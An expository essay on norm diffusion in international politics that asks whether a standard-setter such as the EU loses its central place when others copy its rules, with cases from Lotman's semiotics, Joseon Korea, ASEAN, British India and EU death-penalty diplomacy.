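# Norm diffusion and the influence of the leader: does a standard-setter lose its central place when others adopt its rules?

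## What it means for a standard-setter to lose influence

Norm diffusion is the spread of a rule of conduct from the actor that first wrote it to others that adopt it. Political scientists have traced it in women's suffrage, tax law and national constitutions, and the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent example. The European Commission proposed its Artificial Intelligence Act in 2021. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), the resulting law is the first binding AI regulation to affect more than one country, and it also applies to companies outside the European Union (EU) whose systems affect people inside it. If a dozen other governments passed laws on the same pattern, one could conclude that the EU governs AI far beyond its borders. But the EU could also lose influence, because those governments would have their own regulators and courts to interpret their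 laws, and less reason than before to consult the EU.

Both conclusions fit the same facts. Which one is right depends on what "influence" means, since the word can refer to several things that don't necessarily increase or decrease together.

### Norm, standard and diffusion

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a given kind ought to behave. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) use nearly the same definition in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* and emphasize the "ought", which separates a norm from a habit. There is usually evidence of a norm, because actors who depart from one tend to justify themselves. For example, the United States explained at length why it had to keep using landmines in Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as a sign that a norm against landmines was forming, since otherwise there would have been nothing to explain.

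A standard is a norm written down precisely enough for others to check compliance, whether or not it is law. For example, "Companies should test dangerous AI systems before release" is a norm, while a document that lists the tests and the results that would block a release is a standard. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, reports a similar distinction by the political scientist Kurt Weyland, between a general principle and a specific model. Governments tend to copy a model, such as Chile's privatised pensions of the 1980s, without major adaptation, but those that accept a principle, such as universal health coverage, build quite different systems. It is therefore usually easier to trace a standard from its author to those who copied it than to trace a norm.

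Diffusion is the process by which one actor's adoption of a rule makes adoption by others more likely. The leader is the actor whose rule the others copied, whatever its military or economic rank, and an adopter is an actor that takes over all or part of the rule. Copying is hard to show because diffusion is only one of the processes that can produce similar laws. If five governments pass rules on chatbots in the year after chatbots become popular, all five may have reacted to chatbots rather than to each other. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, start by assuming that each government decides alone, and accept diffusion only where domestic conditions cannot explain the timing. Similarly, *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), which covers the public registers in which governments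 list the AI systems they use, treats clusters of similar registers in time and place as a hint of diffusion, not as a test of how it happened.

Simmons and colleagues sort the ways in which one government's choice can affect another's into four mechanisms:

- Coercion is pressure from a stronger actor that controls something the weaker one wants. The EU, for instance, admits new members only if they take over its body of law.
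- Competition is the wish to keep trade or investment from going to a rival. A country that exports coffee to Europe becomes more likely to sign an investment treaty once other exporters of coffee to Europe have signed.
- Learning is the use of other countries' results as evidence, as when a health ministry looks at cigarette consumption in countries with smoking bans before it proposes a ban.
- Emulation is adoption because a rule has come to seem proper, whatever its results. Governments that abuse human rights sign human rights treaties all the same, to signal commitment to a global norm.

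These mechanisms are hard to tell apart. A government that liberalises its economy during an International Monetary Fund programme may be obeying the loan conditions, or it may believe the Fund's economists. Coercion is also weaker than it looks from outside. Gilardi cites studies that found no link between World Bank loans and pension reform. In the concluding chapter of their joint work, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons find strong support for competition and emulation, but doubt that governments ever learn in the fully rational way that economics textbooks describe.

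How a rule spreads affects how much influence the leader keeps. Coercion works only while the leader has something to give or withhold. Competition occurs mainly between equals, so a rule can spread among rival exporters without further action by the leader. Governments that learn from experience elsewhere can study any adopter with good results, and may well prefer one that resembles them. Emulation is the least predictable of the four mechanisms, since governments imitate both prestigious states and their own peers.

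### What becomes of a norm's author

The best-known account of how norms spread is Finnemore and Sikkink's three-stage life cycle. In the first stage, emergence, people with strong convictions, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of states to adopt a norm. Once enough states have adopted it, rarely fewer than about a third of all states, a cascade begins. More states then adopt the norm because others have, out of a wish for legitimacy, conformity or esteem. In the last stage, internalisation, the norm becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone debates it.

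Women's suffrage fits the pattern well. Twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls Conference, and until then no state had done so without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including some with no domestic pressure. Support for the landmine ban grew faster. About 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported it by May 1997, and 124 had accepted the treaty by December.

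These figures count adopters and give no information about the standard-setter. (Finnemore and Sikkink use "norm leaders" for the whole first group of adopting states, not for the one whose text the others copied.) They offer only examples of what later happened to standard-setters, and the examples differ. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross to protect the wounded in war. After states signed the first Geneva Convention, the organisation stayed central to the norm by helping states teach the rules to their soldiers and by collecting and publicising reports of violations. The United States, by contrast, first supported a ban on landmines and then refused the treaty, and the cascade continued without it. Several of the founding campaigners for women's suffrage were American or British, yet New Zealand, Australia and Finland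 gave women the vote first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later.

A standard-setter's influence is even harder to judge once a norm has been internalised. Few people today argue over whether armies may capture medics as spoils of war, and few need to consult anyone about it. This could be the deepest influence the norm's author can have, or the point at which the author becomes unnecessary. The life cycle model leaves that question open. The semiotician Yuri Lotman, whose stages of reception end with the receiver sending out models of its own, took a definite view of what happens to the author.

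### Four measures of influence

Answering the question requires dividing influence into parts that can be observed separately. The four-part division below was created for this report and is not an established scheme in the literature.

Reach is the number of actors whose rule derives from the leader's. Sometimes the origin is beyond doubt. Gilardi describes how Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so literally that the Venezuelan law mentioned the wishes of the Mexican legislature and blacklisted Venezuela itself, which was on Mexico's list. Most cases are less clear, because adopters take a few features, mix several models, or reshape a foreign norm to fit their own beliefs and institutions (known as localisation). According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's data protection act borrows vocabulary from the EU's template even where it does not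 borrow the structure. Whether India then adds to the EU's reach depends on how much borrowing counts as enough, which is a matter of judgement. Similarity scores, which measure how closely legal texts resemble each other, can inform that judgement but not settle it.

Direct-source share is the share of adopters that copied the leader directly, rather than another adopter or a rival. For example, Portugal's constitution of 1822 borrowed heavily from the Spanish one of 1812. A third country that worked from the Portuguese text would add to Spain's reach but lower Spain's direct-source share.

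"Following of later changes" measures whether adopters change their rules when the leader changes its own. California tightened its car emission rules in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, and both times carmakers had to comply or lose an important market, so California scores high. A leader scores low if adopters copy the first version of its law and ignore the amendments, even if they copied the original faithfully.

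The fourth measure, authority over meaning, is whether others accept the leader's interpretation, certification or enforcement of the rule. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Wiener 2015) discusses two South American cases. The Andean Community, a regional organisation, explicitly modelled its court on the European Court of Justice, but that court interprets Andean law. Mercosur, a trade bloc, inaugurated a parliament on the EU's pattern in 2006, but the parliament remained without political power. Wiener argues that outsiders choose "bits and pieces" of EU law for their own purposes, and that scholars have to look for the meaning of a borrowed institution where it is adopted. If she is right, a leader should expect copying alone to do less for its authority over meaning than for its standing on any other measure.

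There may be a trade-off between how widely a norm spreads and how closely adopters keep its original meaning. Braun, Avdic and colleagues (2017), in *The EU's Normative Impact on its Neighbourhood*, describe a dilemma of elasticity. A norm has to be flexible enough for people in a different setting to make it their own, but if it is too flexible, it may lose its substance. A standard-setter that lets adopters change the meaning may therefore gain more of them, but they may adopt little of the original norm.

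A leader's reach can grow while its direct-source share falls, even when every copy is perfect. If four actors copy a leader's rule and eight more then copy those four, two for each, all twelve rules descend from the leader's. Its reach has tripled from 4 to 12, but it is the direct source of only 4 of the 12 (33%), and its share of new adoptions has fallen from all of them in the first wave to none in the second.

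Researchers who study how messages spread online measure this difference in shape with structural virality. They draw the spread as a tree with the original source at the root, then take the average distance between all pairs of points in the tree. If all twelve adopters had copied the leader directly, the average would be 144/78, or about 1.8 steps. In the two-wave case it is 216/78, or about 2.8. A low value indicates a broadcast from one source, and a high value indicates a chain in which intermediaries do much of the passing on. *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?* (2020), which applied the measure to Twitter, infers that in a tree with high structural virality, some of the points between the root and the edge must have been influential too.

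The fall in the leader's direct-source share to 33% is weaker evidence of lost influence than it may seem. In the example, four first-wave adopters copy the leader and two second-wave adopters copy each of them, so the leader is still the largest single source. Its share had to fall as soon as anyone copied a copy, and that weakens its influence only if the intermediaries alter the rule or stop passing on its changes. Suppose the leader amends its rule, and each second-wave adopter looks only at the text it copied. If one first-wave adopter ignores the amendment, its two copyists never see it, and the leader loses three of its twelve followers. If all four pass the amendment on, it reaches all twelve, and the leader has lost no influence despite its 33% share.

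### Telling the effect of copying from other causes

A leader can lose influence for many reasons besides the copying of its rules, and most widely copied rules are old enough for several of those reasons to have been at work. The same test therefore applies to every case, from constitutions to military AI. If copying causes the loss, the loss should come after adoption. It should be greatest where adoption is deepest, because a state that adopted the whole law, staffed a regulator and trained its own lawyers needs the leader less than a state that borrowed two phrases. Adopters should also benefit more than outsiders, for example if later states model their rules on the adopters' versions or accept the adopters' reading of the rule.

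A standard-setter may lose influence for four reasons other than the adoption of its rules by others, and each would leave different evidence. Its rule may become outdated, for instance because technology has changed since it was drafted, and the rule should then lose its appeal whether or not anyone copied it. The leader may repeal, delay or refuse its own rule, as the United States did when it turned away from the landmine treaty, and the loss of influence should then date from that decision. The leader's power may decline in general, in which case its influence should shrink in unrelated fields too, including those where nobody copied it. Finally, a competitor may offer a better template.

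A standard-setter may lose influence to a rival whose model is simply cheaper to adopt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares the EU's data rules with a Chinese model, which spreads through infrastructure and the terms attached to it, and an Indian one, which spreads through India's digital payment system and the country's advocacy of publicly built digital infrastructure. The book predicts that developing economies will choose based more on the cost of adoption than on the quality of the rights on offer. If a government picks the Indian model because it is cheaper, the EU loses influence for a reason unrelated to how many countries had already copied its law.

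The weakest part of the test is the one about depth, because the states that copy most thoroughly are often the ones that depend most on the leader. In one estimate that Gilardi cites, the prospect of joining the EU accounts for about 40% of the variation in regulatory quality among the post-communist countries. These states may stay loyal because they want membership, which would hide any independence they had gained by copying. So if deep adopters remain close to the leader, that counts against the copying explanation only where the leader has no such reward to offer.

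A country that adopted a standard-setter's rules may later compete with it. India, for example, took vocabulary from the EU and now promotes its own model. But its chief exports are payment systems and a way of building public infrastructure, which did not come from the EU's data law. To attribute a standard-setter's loss of influence to a former adopter's copying, one would have to show that the borrowed part of the rule helped the adopter compete.

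## Why being copied might cost a leader its central place

Lotman taught at the University of Tartu in Soviet Estonia and wrote about poems, novels and fashions, not laws. But he described step by step how a culture that absorbs foreign models may take the place of the culture they came from.

### A rigid centre and an inventive periphery

Lotman (2005; first published in Russian in 1984), in *On the semiosphere*, argues that a language or text has meaning only within a larger space of languages and texts, which he calls the semiosphere. The dominant languages occupy the core of this space. Structures are looser towards the edge, where foreign material keeps coming in.

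The core becomes rigid because its own members write down its rules. Once someone writes a grammar of the dominant language, there is a correct way to use it, and the language changes more slowly. The grammar describes usage at the periphery badly or not at all, so new forms meet less resistance there and develop faster. In time the periphery takes over the core's role, and the old core becomes peripheral. A legal counterpart would be a regulator whose law has accumulated twenty years of guidance and court rulings. Every amendment has to fit that guidance and those rulings, whereas a country drafting its first statute has much more freedom.

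Lotman uses ancient Rome to illustrate how a fast-growing culture draws in outsiders and turns them into its periphery. The periphery then grows, sends its own structures back to the centre, and eventually conquers the centre's culture. The centre may call for a return to basics, but by then new structures are already at work under the old names. Lotman presents this as a general pattern, though his one-paragraph sketch of Rome names no particular people, law or date.

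The boundary of a semiosphere translates foreign texts into local terms, so nothing enters it unchanged. Monticelli (2017) reports in *From Modelling to Untranslatability* that Lotman had argued in an earlier book that the more two systems differ, the richer the result of recoding one into the other. If this also holds for laws, a loose copy threatens the leader more than a faithful one, because it is more likely to contain something that third countries cannot get from the leader.

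### The stages of reception

Lotman's *Universe of the mind* (1990) turned this picture into a sequence. *The Concept of Border in Yuri Lotman's Semiotics* (Vólkova Américo, 2017) identifies five stages in it, and *Механизмы диалога* ("Mechanisms of Dialogue"), a Russian course text from the Open University of Kazakhstan, describes the later stages in more detail.

The sequence begins when a culture imports foreign texts. The texts still seem foreign, which gives them prestige. Anyone who knows the foreign language belongs to the elite, and people regard works in their own language as inferior. They want to break with their past and believe the foreign outlook will rescue them from it.

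Next, the imports and the home culture adapt to each other as translations and adaptations multiply. People look for their roots again and present the new ideas as having grown naturally out of the tradition they had been ready to discard.

In the third stage, receivers separate the idea from the country it came from. They come to believe that this country put into practice only a distorted version of a higher idea, and that the idea's natural home is with them. Hostility to the country of origin grows at the same time.

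The receiving culture then absorbs the imported texts and begins to produce many new works of its own. These works are based on codes that an outside influence first prompted but that have since changed into something original.

Finally, the receiver becomes a transmitter, sending its texts to regions it now regards as peripheral and to its former source. Lotman adds that the receiver releases far more energy than the source did and affects a much wider region.

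The third stage matters most for a standard-setter. Until then, receivers don't separate the idea from its author, so respect for the idea is also respect for the author. Once they do, they see the author's version as one attempt among several and can judge it against the idea itself, without changing a word of the rule. The leader keeps its reach, because everyone still has its rule, but loses final authority over what the rule means.

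Vólkova Américo illustrates the sequence with Russia's reception of French culture. After Peter the Great's reforms, eighteenth-century nobles spoke French and read Rousseau, who had attacked civilisation as corrupt and praised natural man. When Napoleon invaded in 1812, Russians came to see France as Rousseau's corrupt civilisation. They identified natural man with the Russian peasant and described Russian as the language given by nature, using a French idea to condemn France. In *War and Peace*, Tolstoy's main characters use French for salon talk and Russian for what they really feel. By the second half of the century, readers around the world had taken up Tolstoy and Dostoevsky, and Russia was exporting texts of its own. In the mid-twentieth century it went back to receiving them from the West.

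This example shows that Russia gained influence, but not that France lost any. People who discovered Tolstoy did not have to stop reading French novels. The timing also does not fit well with an explanation based on copying, because the turn against France came after a century of borrowing and immediately after an invasion.

Lotman acknowledged that the cycle often stops early and needs favourable conditions, including a wish for contact on both sides. He added that texts flow from many centres at once, and that the same place can be a centre in one respect and a periphery in another. These caveats are sensible, but they make the theory hard to refute, because an incomplete cycle can be attributed to unfavourable conditions instead of counting against it. A leader's decline is ambiguous evidence too, since Lotman thought that many apparent declines are pauses in which a culture takes in material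 before it transmits again.

### From culture to international relations

*Unpacking the Post-Soviet* (Makarychev and Yatsyk, 2017) applies Lotman's ideas to relations between states. In this reading, centres tend to impose their systems of meanings and norms on a periphery that often finds them alien, and boundaries filter and domesticate what arrives. It adds the concept of re-signification, in which actors at the margins of a political structure use an established term in a new or unauthorised context to change its meaning. It also distinguishes a periphery, which depends on the core, from a margin, which has some freedom to act and may even help to define the core.

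Another of Makarychev and Yatsyk's concepts, autocommunication, concerns the leader itself. It means speech that needs no outsider to confirm it. They think political language built on values makes autocommunication more likely, in democracies as well as autocracies. A standard-setter convinced that its rule expresses universal values might therefore pay little attention to what adopters have done with the rule, and be slow to notice that they had stopped asking its opinion.

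Makarychev and Yatsyk apply these concepts mainly to post-Soviet Russia, and their work provides terms for describing cases more than it tests the concepts. They also point out that Lotman's school centred on Europe and that he hardly theorised the Orient. A case from East Asia therefore shows whether his sequence works outside the region for which he devised it.

### Joseon Korea after the fall of the Ming

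The Joseon dynasty, which ruled Korea from 1392, took its official doctrine from China. This doctrine, the Neo-Confucianism systematised by the twelfth-century philosopher Zhu Xi, governed state examinations, family ritual and the conduct of kings. Joseon paid tribute to China's Ming dynasty, whose armies helped it repel a Japanese invasion in the 1590s. Then the Manchus, whom Korean scholars considered barbarians, invaded Korea twice and forced its king to submit in 1637. In 1644 Chinese rebels took Beijing and the Ming emperor hanged himself. Within weeks the Manchus had seized the city for their own Qing dynasty.

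Many Korean scholars concluded that Confucian civilisation now survived only in Korea. They argued that civilisation consisted of rites, learning and dress, and did not depend on territory or descent. Korean envoys noted that Chinese men now had to wear the Manchu queue, while they themselves still wore Ming-style robes. In 1704 King Sukjong built an altar in the palace grounds for sacrifices to the Ming emperor who had sent troops to Korea in the 1590s. Scholars still dated private writings by the reign of the last Ming emperor in Beijing long after his death. Joseon nevertheless sent regular tribute to the Qing throughout this period.

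This looks much like Lotman's third stage, because the Koreans separated an idea from its country of origin and claimed to hold it in a purer form. But they were hostile to the Qing, not to the dynasty they had learned from.

Historians disagree about how to interpret Joseon Korea's claim to be the centre. An older view, common in writing from the period of Japanese colonial rule, treated Korean devotion to the Ming as subservience. In the 1990s the South Korean historian Jung Ok-ja interpreted it as the cultural confidence of a country that now saw itself as the centre. Kye Seung-bum has objected that Joseon claimed this position only as heir to the Ming, so its authority still depended on the Ming. Koreans of the time were divided too. In the late eighteenth century Pak Jega and other scholars of the "Northern Learning" group argued that Korea should stop despising the Qing and learn from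 its technology and trade.

The timing suggests that conquest, rather than copying, displaced the Chinese centre. Joseon had copied Ming China for about 250 years and was among its most loyal tributaries throughout, and the claim to be the sole heir appeared only after the Ming had fallen. If deep adoption were enough to make a leader dispensable, signs of this should have appeared much earlier.

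In the sixteenth century the Korean philosopher Yi Hwang attacked the teachings of Wang Yangming, a Ming thinker who had departed from Zhu Xi and won a large following in China. Korean scholars were confident enough to tell the Chinese, while the Ming was still in power, that they had strayed from Zhu Xi's doctrine. Copying the doctrine had weakened China's authority to interpret it but had not weakened Korea's loyalty.

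Joseon did not gain the Ming's followers either. Japanese scholars read Joseon's Yi Hwang, but after 1644 some Japanese writers claimed the central place for Japan, and Vietnamese rulers made a similar claim for Vietnam. The Qing had the strongest position, and it was also an adopter. It revived the civil service examinations within two years of taking Beijing and governed largely through Ming institutions. The Ming lost its central place through conquest, but copying helps to explain why several states had the learning to claim that place.

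### Localisation and subsidiarity

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the political scientist Amitav Acharya describes a more peaceful way for adopters to gain control, called localisation. Local actors look for a version of the foreign norm that suits them, remove the parts that don't fit and attach the rest to a local tradition. Acharya expects this where local norms are strong and respected local figures promote the new idea.

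His main evidence comes from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Around 1990, Australia and Canada proposed an Asian counterpart to the Helsinki process, the Cold War conference in which European states, the United States and Canada had discussed security and human rights. ASEAN governments feared outside interference and a loss of control. A network of Southeast Asian think tanks then recast the proposal as an extension of ASEAN's habit of informal consultation. This led to the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994. The forum kept the idea that rivals should discuss security together, but dropped binding commitments and scrutiny of human rights.

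Acharya contrasts this with a failed proposal from 1998, when Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, suggested that ASEAN members be free to comment on each other's internal affairs where these affected the region. Most members rejected the idea because it conflicted directly with their norm of non-interference.

ASEAN, a group of small and middle-sized states, chaired the forum, in which the United States, China, Russia and the European Union all took part. By localising a European idea and hosting its Asian version, ASEAN gained a central place in Asian security talks that had not existed before. But the European participants in the Helsinki process lost no followers as a result, because they had never led such talks there.

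Acharya's *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011) examines how weaker states make their own rules. It defines norm subsidiarity as the creation of rules by local actors to protect their autonomy when stronger powers neglect, violate or abuse existing ones. Localisation imports a foreign norm, whereas subsidiarity may produce a local norm that spreads abroad. In 1955, 29 Asian and African governments met at Bandung in Indonesia, endorsed non-intervention and opposed collective defence arrangements that served the particular interests of the big powers. This opposition was aimed partly at the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, an American-led alliance founded the year before. Thailand and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian states to join the alliance, which disbanded in 1977.

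The leader does lose influence here, but mainly through its own conduct. The Bandung governments objected to domination and to their exclusion from decisions, and would have had the same grievance even if they had copied nothing. But they did copy the principles they used to express it, sovereign equality and non-intervention, which European states had long claimed for themselves and denied to their colonies.

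### The identity problem and the norm turned against its author

The EU's reputation depends partly on its difference from other powers, which disappears if other countries become like it. Scholars who call the EU a "normative power", Ian Manners's term for an actor able to define what passes for normal in world politics, usually contrast it with states that rely on armies or money. Neuman Stanivukovic and Neuman, in *Framing the Normative Paradox*, find that the EU's need to set itself apart causes problems even before other countries adopt its norms. The EU has to promote democracy abroad to sustain its influence, but it justifies its own identity by continuing to describe the outside world as undemocratic, which makes other countries less likely to adopt its norms. They suggest that this conflict has kept the EU from meaningful success in Eastern Europe, the Western Balkans and the Maghreb.

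The EU would then lose either the contrast or some of its followers. But the eight formerly communist countries that joined in 2004 are a counterexample. The EU treated them as unfinished democracies during the 1990s, and they still adopted its rules because the EU offered them membership. It made no such offer to the Maghreb countries, which may explain the disappointing results there without any appeal to identity. A leader can also remain proud of having been first after others adopt its rule, though having been first gives it no say over how the rule develops.

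Imitators can damage a leader more directly by judging it by its own norms. Bettiza and Lewis's *Authoritarian Powers and Norm Contestation in the Liberal International Order* describes two ways Russia and China do this. In one, "liberal performance", a government adopts liberal language faithfully and applies it to the West. A 2011 Russian foreign ministry report on human rights in other countries criticised American surveillance and the EU's treatment of Roma and migrants. Chinese reports in 2015 and 2017 covered gun violence, racial discrimination and torture by the United States. These documents imitate the US State Department's human rights reports.

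In "liberal mimicry", a government keeps the form of a liberal norm but changes its content. Russian officials invoked the "responsibility to protect", a norm about shielding populations from mass atrocities, to justify interventions in Georgia and Ukraine on behalf of ethnic Russians and Russian speakers. Regional organisations led by Russia and China also send election observers to post-Soviet countries. These observers, whom Bettiza and Lewis call "zombie monitors" after a term from the political scientist Alexander Cooley, regularly contradict those from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

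Such attacks can harm a norm's author without harming the norm. Bettiza and Lewis cite research suggesting that disputes over how to apply a norm may strengthen it, because both sides accept that it is valid. The accused government still looks hypocritical, and others become less willing to let it set the next standard. But Bettiza and Lewis are more convincing about the purpose of these tactics than about their effect. Their example of a concrete loss is the widespread opposition to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, but that opposition came before all the reports they quote, and the invasion itself can explain it. The United States also exposed itself to the charge of hypocrisy by departing from its own norms, and imitators only made that departure easier to publicise.

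### The erosion argument and its weak points

These accounts differ in many ways, but together they suggest a single argument that copying erodes a leader's influence:

1. Part of a leader's standing comes from being the source of a rule that others need.
2. Adopting the rule builds competence in the adopters, who learn to interpret, apply and improve it.
3. Later adopters can turn to these competent adopters for a model or for advice.
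4. As they do so, the leader's part in the life of the rule shrinks.

One objection to the first premise is that leaders owe their standing to power, and people merely credit it to their ideas. Joseon paid tribute to the Qing, whose culture its scholars despised, because the Qing had an army. But the Qing could not persuade those scholars that it represented civilisation, and they continued to revere the Ming, which no longer had any soldiers. Getting others to accept a leader's interpretation seems to require more than the power to make them comply. The premise is therefore plausible for authority over meaning but weaker for reach, which a big market or a strong army can extend on its own.

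The second premise doesn't account for the possibility that copying builds attachment instead of independence. An adopter's experts learn from the leader's textbooks and may come to define competence by the leader's judgement. Some adopters, such as Mercosur with its powerless parliament, gain no competence at all. A defender of the argument can answer that attachment and competence may grow together, as they did in Korea, where Yi Hwang criticised Ming thinkers while his country stayed loyal to the Ming. But if competence can lie unused for generations until a war or a scandal breaks the attachment, copying is at most a necessary condition of the leader's loss and isn't sufficient without the war or scandal.

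Under the third premise, later adopters *can* turn elsewhere, but the conclusion holds only if they do. They may prefer the original because it has more prestige, or because only the leader controls something they want, such as market access. They may also claim the central place for themselves, as writers in Japan did. But an adapted version may suit them better. ASEAN's version of the Helsinki idea attracted Asian governments that had resisted the European one. Which tendency is stronger probably varies by field, and finding out requires a record of who copied whom.

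The fourth premise rests on a confusion between share and amount. Suppose ten questions a year arise about a new rule and the leader answers all of them. Twenty years later, a hundred arise each year and the leader answers forty. Its share has fallen from 100% to 40%, but it answers four times as many questions as before. Copying created most of those questions, so it is odd to call the result a loss.

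That objection holds when the leader and the adopters answer different questions, but not when they give different answers to the same question. When OSCE observers call an election flawed and observers from a Russian-led organisation approve it, the OSCE doesn't gain influence, even though the rival mission copied its form. The government that held the election can cite whichever verdict suits it.

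## Why being copied might leave a leader in charge

Copying a leader's rules may tie adopters to the leader rather than make them independent, which would weaken the argument that copying erodes the leader's central place. Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990) built a theory of international order on this possibility in *Socialization and hegemonic power*.

### When foreign elites come to believe

Ikenberry and Kupchan study hegemons, states strong enough to set the terms on which other states deal with each other. A hegemon can change other governments' incentives through threats and payments, or change what their leaders believe is right, which Ikenberry and Kupchan call socialisation. Socialisation requires fewer threats and payments, because leaders who share the hegemon's norms do much of what it wants unprompted. It may also last longer, because beliefs don't vanish when the hegemon's army or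 economy shrinks, so they can keep an international order going "beyond its time".

There are three routes to socialisation:

- In normative persuasion, beliefs change before policy does. The hegemon works through diplomats, cultural exchanges and foreign students.
- In external inducement, a government changes its policy for money or protection, and its beliefs follow.
- In internal reconstruction, the hegemon occupies or colonises a country and rewrites its institutions, which local elites gradually accept as their own.

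Ikenberry and Kupchan give three reasons why compliance that a hegemon has secured with material rewards might turn into conviction. Leaders of the complying states need to justify a policy that would otherwise look like submission, and the hegemon's norms supply a justification. People are also uncomfortable acting against their beliefs, and may adjust the beliefs. Finally, officials who spend years in institutions the hegemon designed tend to absorb the thinking behind them.

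Persuasion alone achieved little in their cases. When US President Woodrow Wilson toured Europe in December 1918 to promote a liberal peace, French and British crowds gave him a hero's welcome. But victory had strengthened conservatives in both governments, and Wilson offered no economic or military aid in return for moderation. He got the League of Nations but had to accept harsh reparations and the occupation of the Rhineland.

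After 1945 the United States had more to offer. It first used a loan to press Britain into dismantling its system of trade preferences for the empire, but the terms drained British reserves within weeks. The Marshall Plan, an aid programme that began in 1947, worked better. It strengthened centrist parties in Britain, France and Italy, and economic recovery made the American ideas behind it more attractive. The Americans also accepted exemptions from free trade that let European governments protect employment and welfare, so the norm that took hold in Europe was partly European.

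The comparison between British rule in India and in Egypt is the most direct evidence that socialisation makes control easier. In India, Britain introduced British-style courts, and schools and universities that taught in English. These produced a new class of lawyers, officials and teachers who believed in much of what they had learned. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, but there it governed through the existing landlords and merchants and opposed expanding universities. When a less cooperative Egyptian ruler took over in 1892, Britain had little except force to rely on. The number of British officials rose from 286 in 1896 to 662 in 1906, and the administration hired some 50,000 informants. Egypt gained formal independence in 1922, twenty-five years before India.

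However, Britain occupied Egypt mainly to guard the Suez Canal and expected to leave soon. That could explain both the shallow reforms and the short occupation, without one having caused the other.

### Whose influence lasted?

Even if socialisation prolonged British rule in India, the same educated class later led the movement to end it. Early Indian nationalists praised British justice and had friends in the British parliament, but they used liberal ideas of representative government to argue that Britain should leave. Ikenberry and Kupchan acknowledge that implanted ideas may develop in directions the hegemon never wanted.

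Indian criminal law shows that a rule can long outlast its author's influence. Britain enacted India's penal code in 1860, and India kept it until 2024, more than 75 years after independence. But India ended appeals to the Privy Council in London in 1949, which gave Indian judges the final say on what the code meant. India also did not follow later British changes. England and Wales legalised most private sex between adult men in 1967, but the ban in India's colonial code survived for another 51 years, until the Indian Supreme Court struck it down for consenting adults in 2018.

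The American occupation of Japan drafted a constitution that took effect in 1947 and banned armed forces. As the Cold War intensified, the United States wanted Japan to rearm, and in a 1953 speech in Tokyo, Vice President Richard Nixon called its disarmament a mistake. Japan created its Self-Defense Forces in 1954, but its governments kept citing the constitution when they declined to fight alongside the United States. Japan contributed about $13 billion to the 1991 Gulf War but no combat troops. The United States kept a great deal of influence over Japan throughout, but the American troops stationed there explain that at least as well as the constitution does.

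These cases suggest that socialisation serves a hegemon as long as the hegemon wants what its norm requires. When it wants something else, the adopters may follow the norm rather than the hegemon. The United States had this problem in Europe in the 1960s and 1970s. It had spent years persuading Europeans to give up their empires, and its own interventions in poorer countries then made them doubt its sincerity.

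Ikenberry and Kupchan claim more about durability than their evidence supports, because they studied only the early years of each relationship. They also note that the influence of beliefs is easiest to see when a hegemon is in decline. In 1990 they thought the United States was declining, but the Soviet Union dissolved the following year, which left the United States stronger. A clearer test came in 2017, when the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement it had largely shaped. The other eleven members went ahead without it and suspended 22 provisions, many of which American negotiators had demanded. Liberal trade rules outlasted American leadership, as the theory predicts, but the remaining members now decided which of those rules to keep.

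### The power to define what is normal

Ian Manners (2002) thinks a leader can influence others without being a hegemon. In *Normative Power Europe*, he argues that the EU's greatest power is normative, the power to shape what others regard as normal. The EU's norms spread through example, announcements, formal agreements, trade and aid, and the presence of its representatives abroad, and local culture affects how people interpret them. Manners thinks what the EU *is* matters more than what it says or does, because it differs from earlier political forms and this difference disposes it to act normatively.

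Setting an example alone seems to have a limited effect. According to *EU normative power and regionalism* (2013), the EU's experience reaches other regional organisations largely indirectly and rarely leads them to build comparable institutions.

Manners's main case is the death penalty. Most governments once regarded executions as a matter for their own criminal law. In 1983 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a protocol abolishing the death penalty in peacetime. Before 1990 only six of the twelve members of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, had abolished it. The EU made abolition part of its foreign policy in 1998 and raised the issue with over twenty countries in the year from July 1999. It also intervened in individual cases, including that of Stan Faulder, a Canadian on death row whom Texas executed in 1999.

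The campaign had more success in countries near the EU. Ukraine promised to suspend executions when it joined the Council of Europe in 1995, then carried out 167 in 1996. It abolished the death penalty only in December 1999, after the EU had begun to press for it. Albania abolished it in 2000, after a threat to withdraw support for its legal reforms. Manners credits the EU with helping to speed up an abolition movement that gained 37 states in about a decade. By 2001 the movement included 109 states, while 86 retained the penalty.

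But Ukraine wanted acceptance in Europe, Albania wanted aid, and Poland and Cyprus, two of Manners's other examples, were negotiating to join the EU. These governments could have abolished the death penalty without coming to see it as abnormal. Azerbaijan and Turkmenistan would be better evidence, because they had no prospect of EU membership, but Manners concedes that he cannot show direct EU involvement in either. Azerbaijan also joined the Council of Europe soon after abolition, and the Council had made a halt to executions a condition of entry.

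In this case the EU was promoting a rule that the Council of Europe had written. The EU had more to offer foreign governments than the Council did, and became the more powerful advocate. Yet the European Court of Human Rights, the Council's court in Strasbourg, still interprets the protocol. So an adopter can take over promoting a norm while the body that wrote it keeps authority over its meaning, provided that body has a court whose rulings the adopters accept.

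Four years later, Manners (2006) made a prediction close to the erosion argument in *The European Union as a Normative Power*. He borrows the term "vanishing mediator" from the French philosopher Étienne Balibar for an institution that brings about a new order and is no longer needed once that order exists. If the EU succeeded in getting its norms accepted everywhere, he writes, it would become "less, not more powerful", because it would simply be normal. In a world without executions, for instance, EU diplomats would have no government to lobby about the death penalty.

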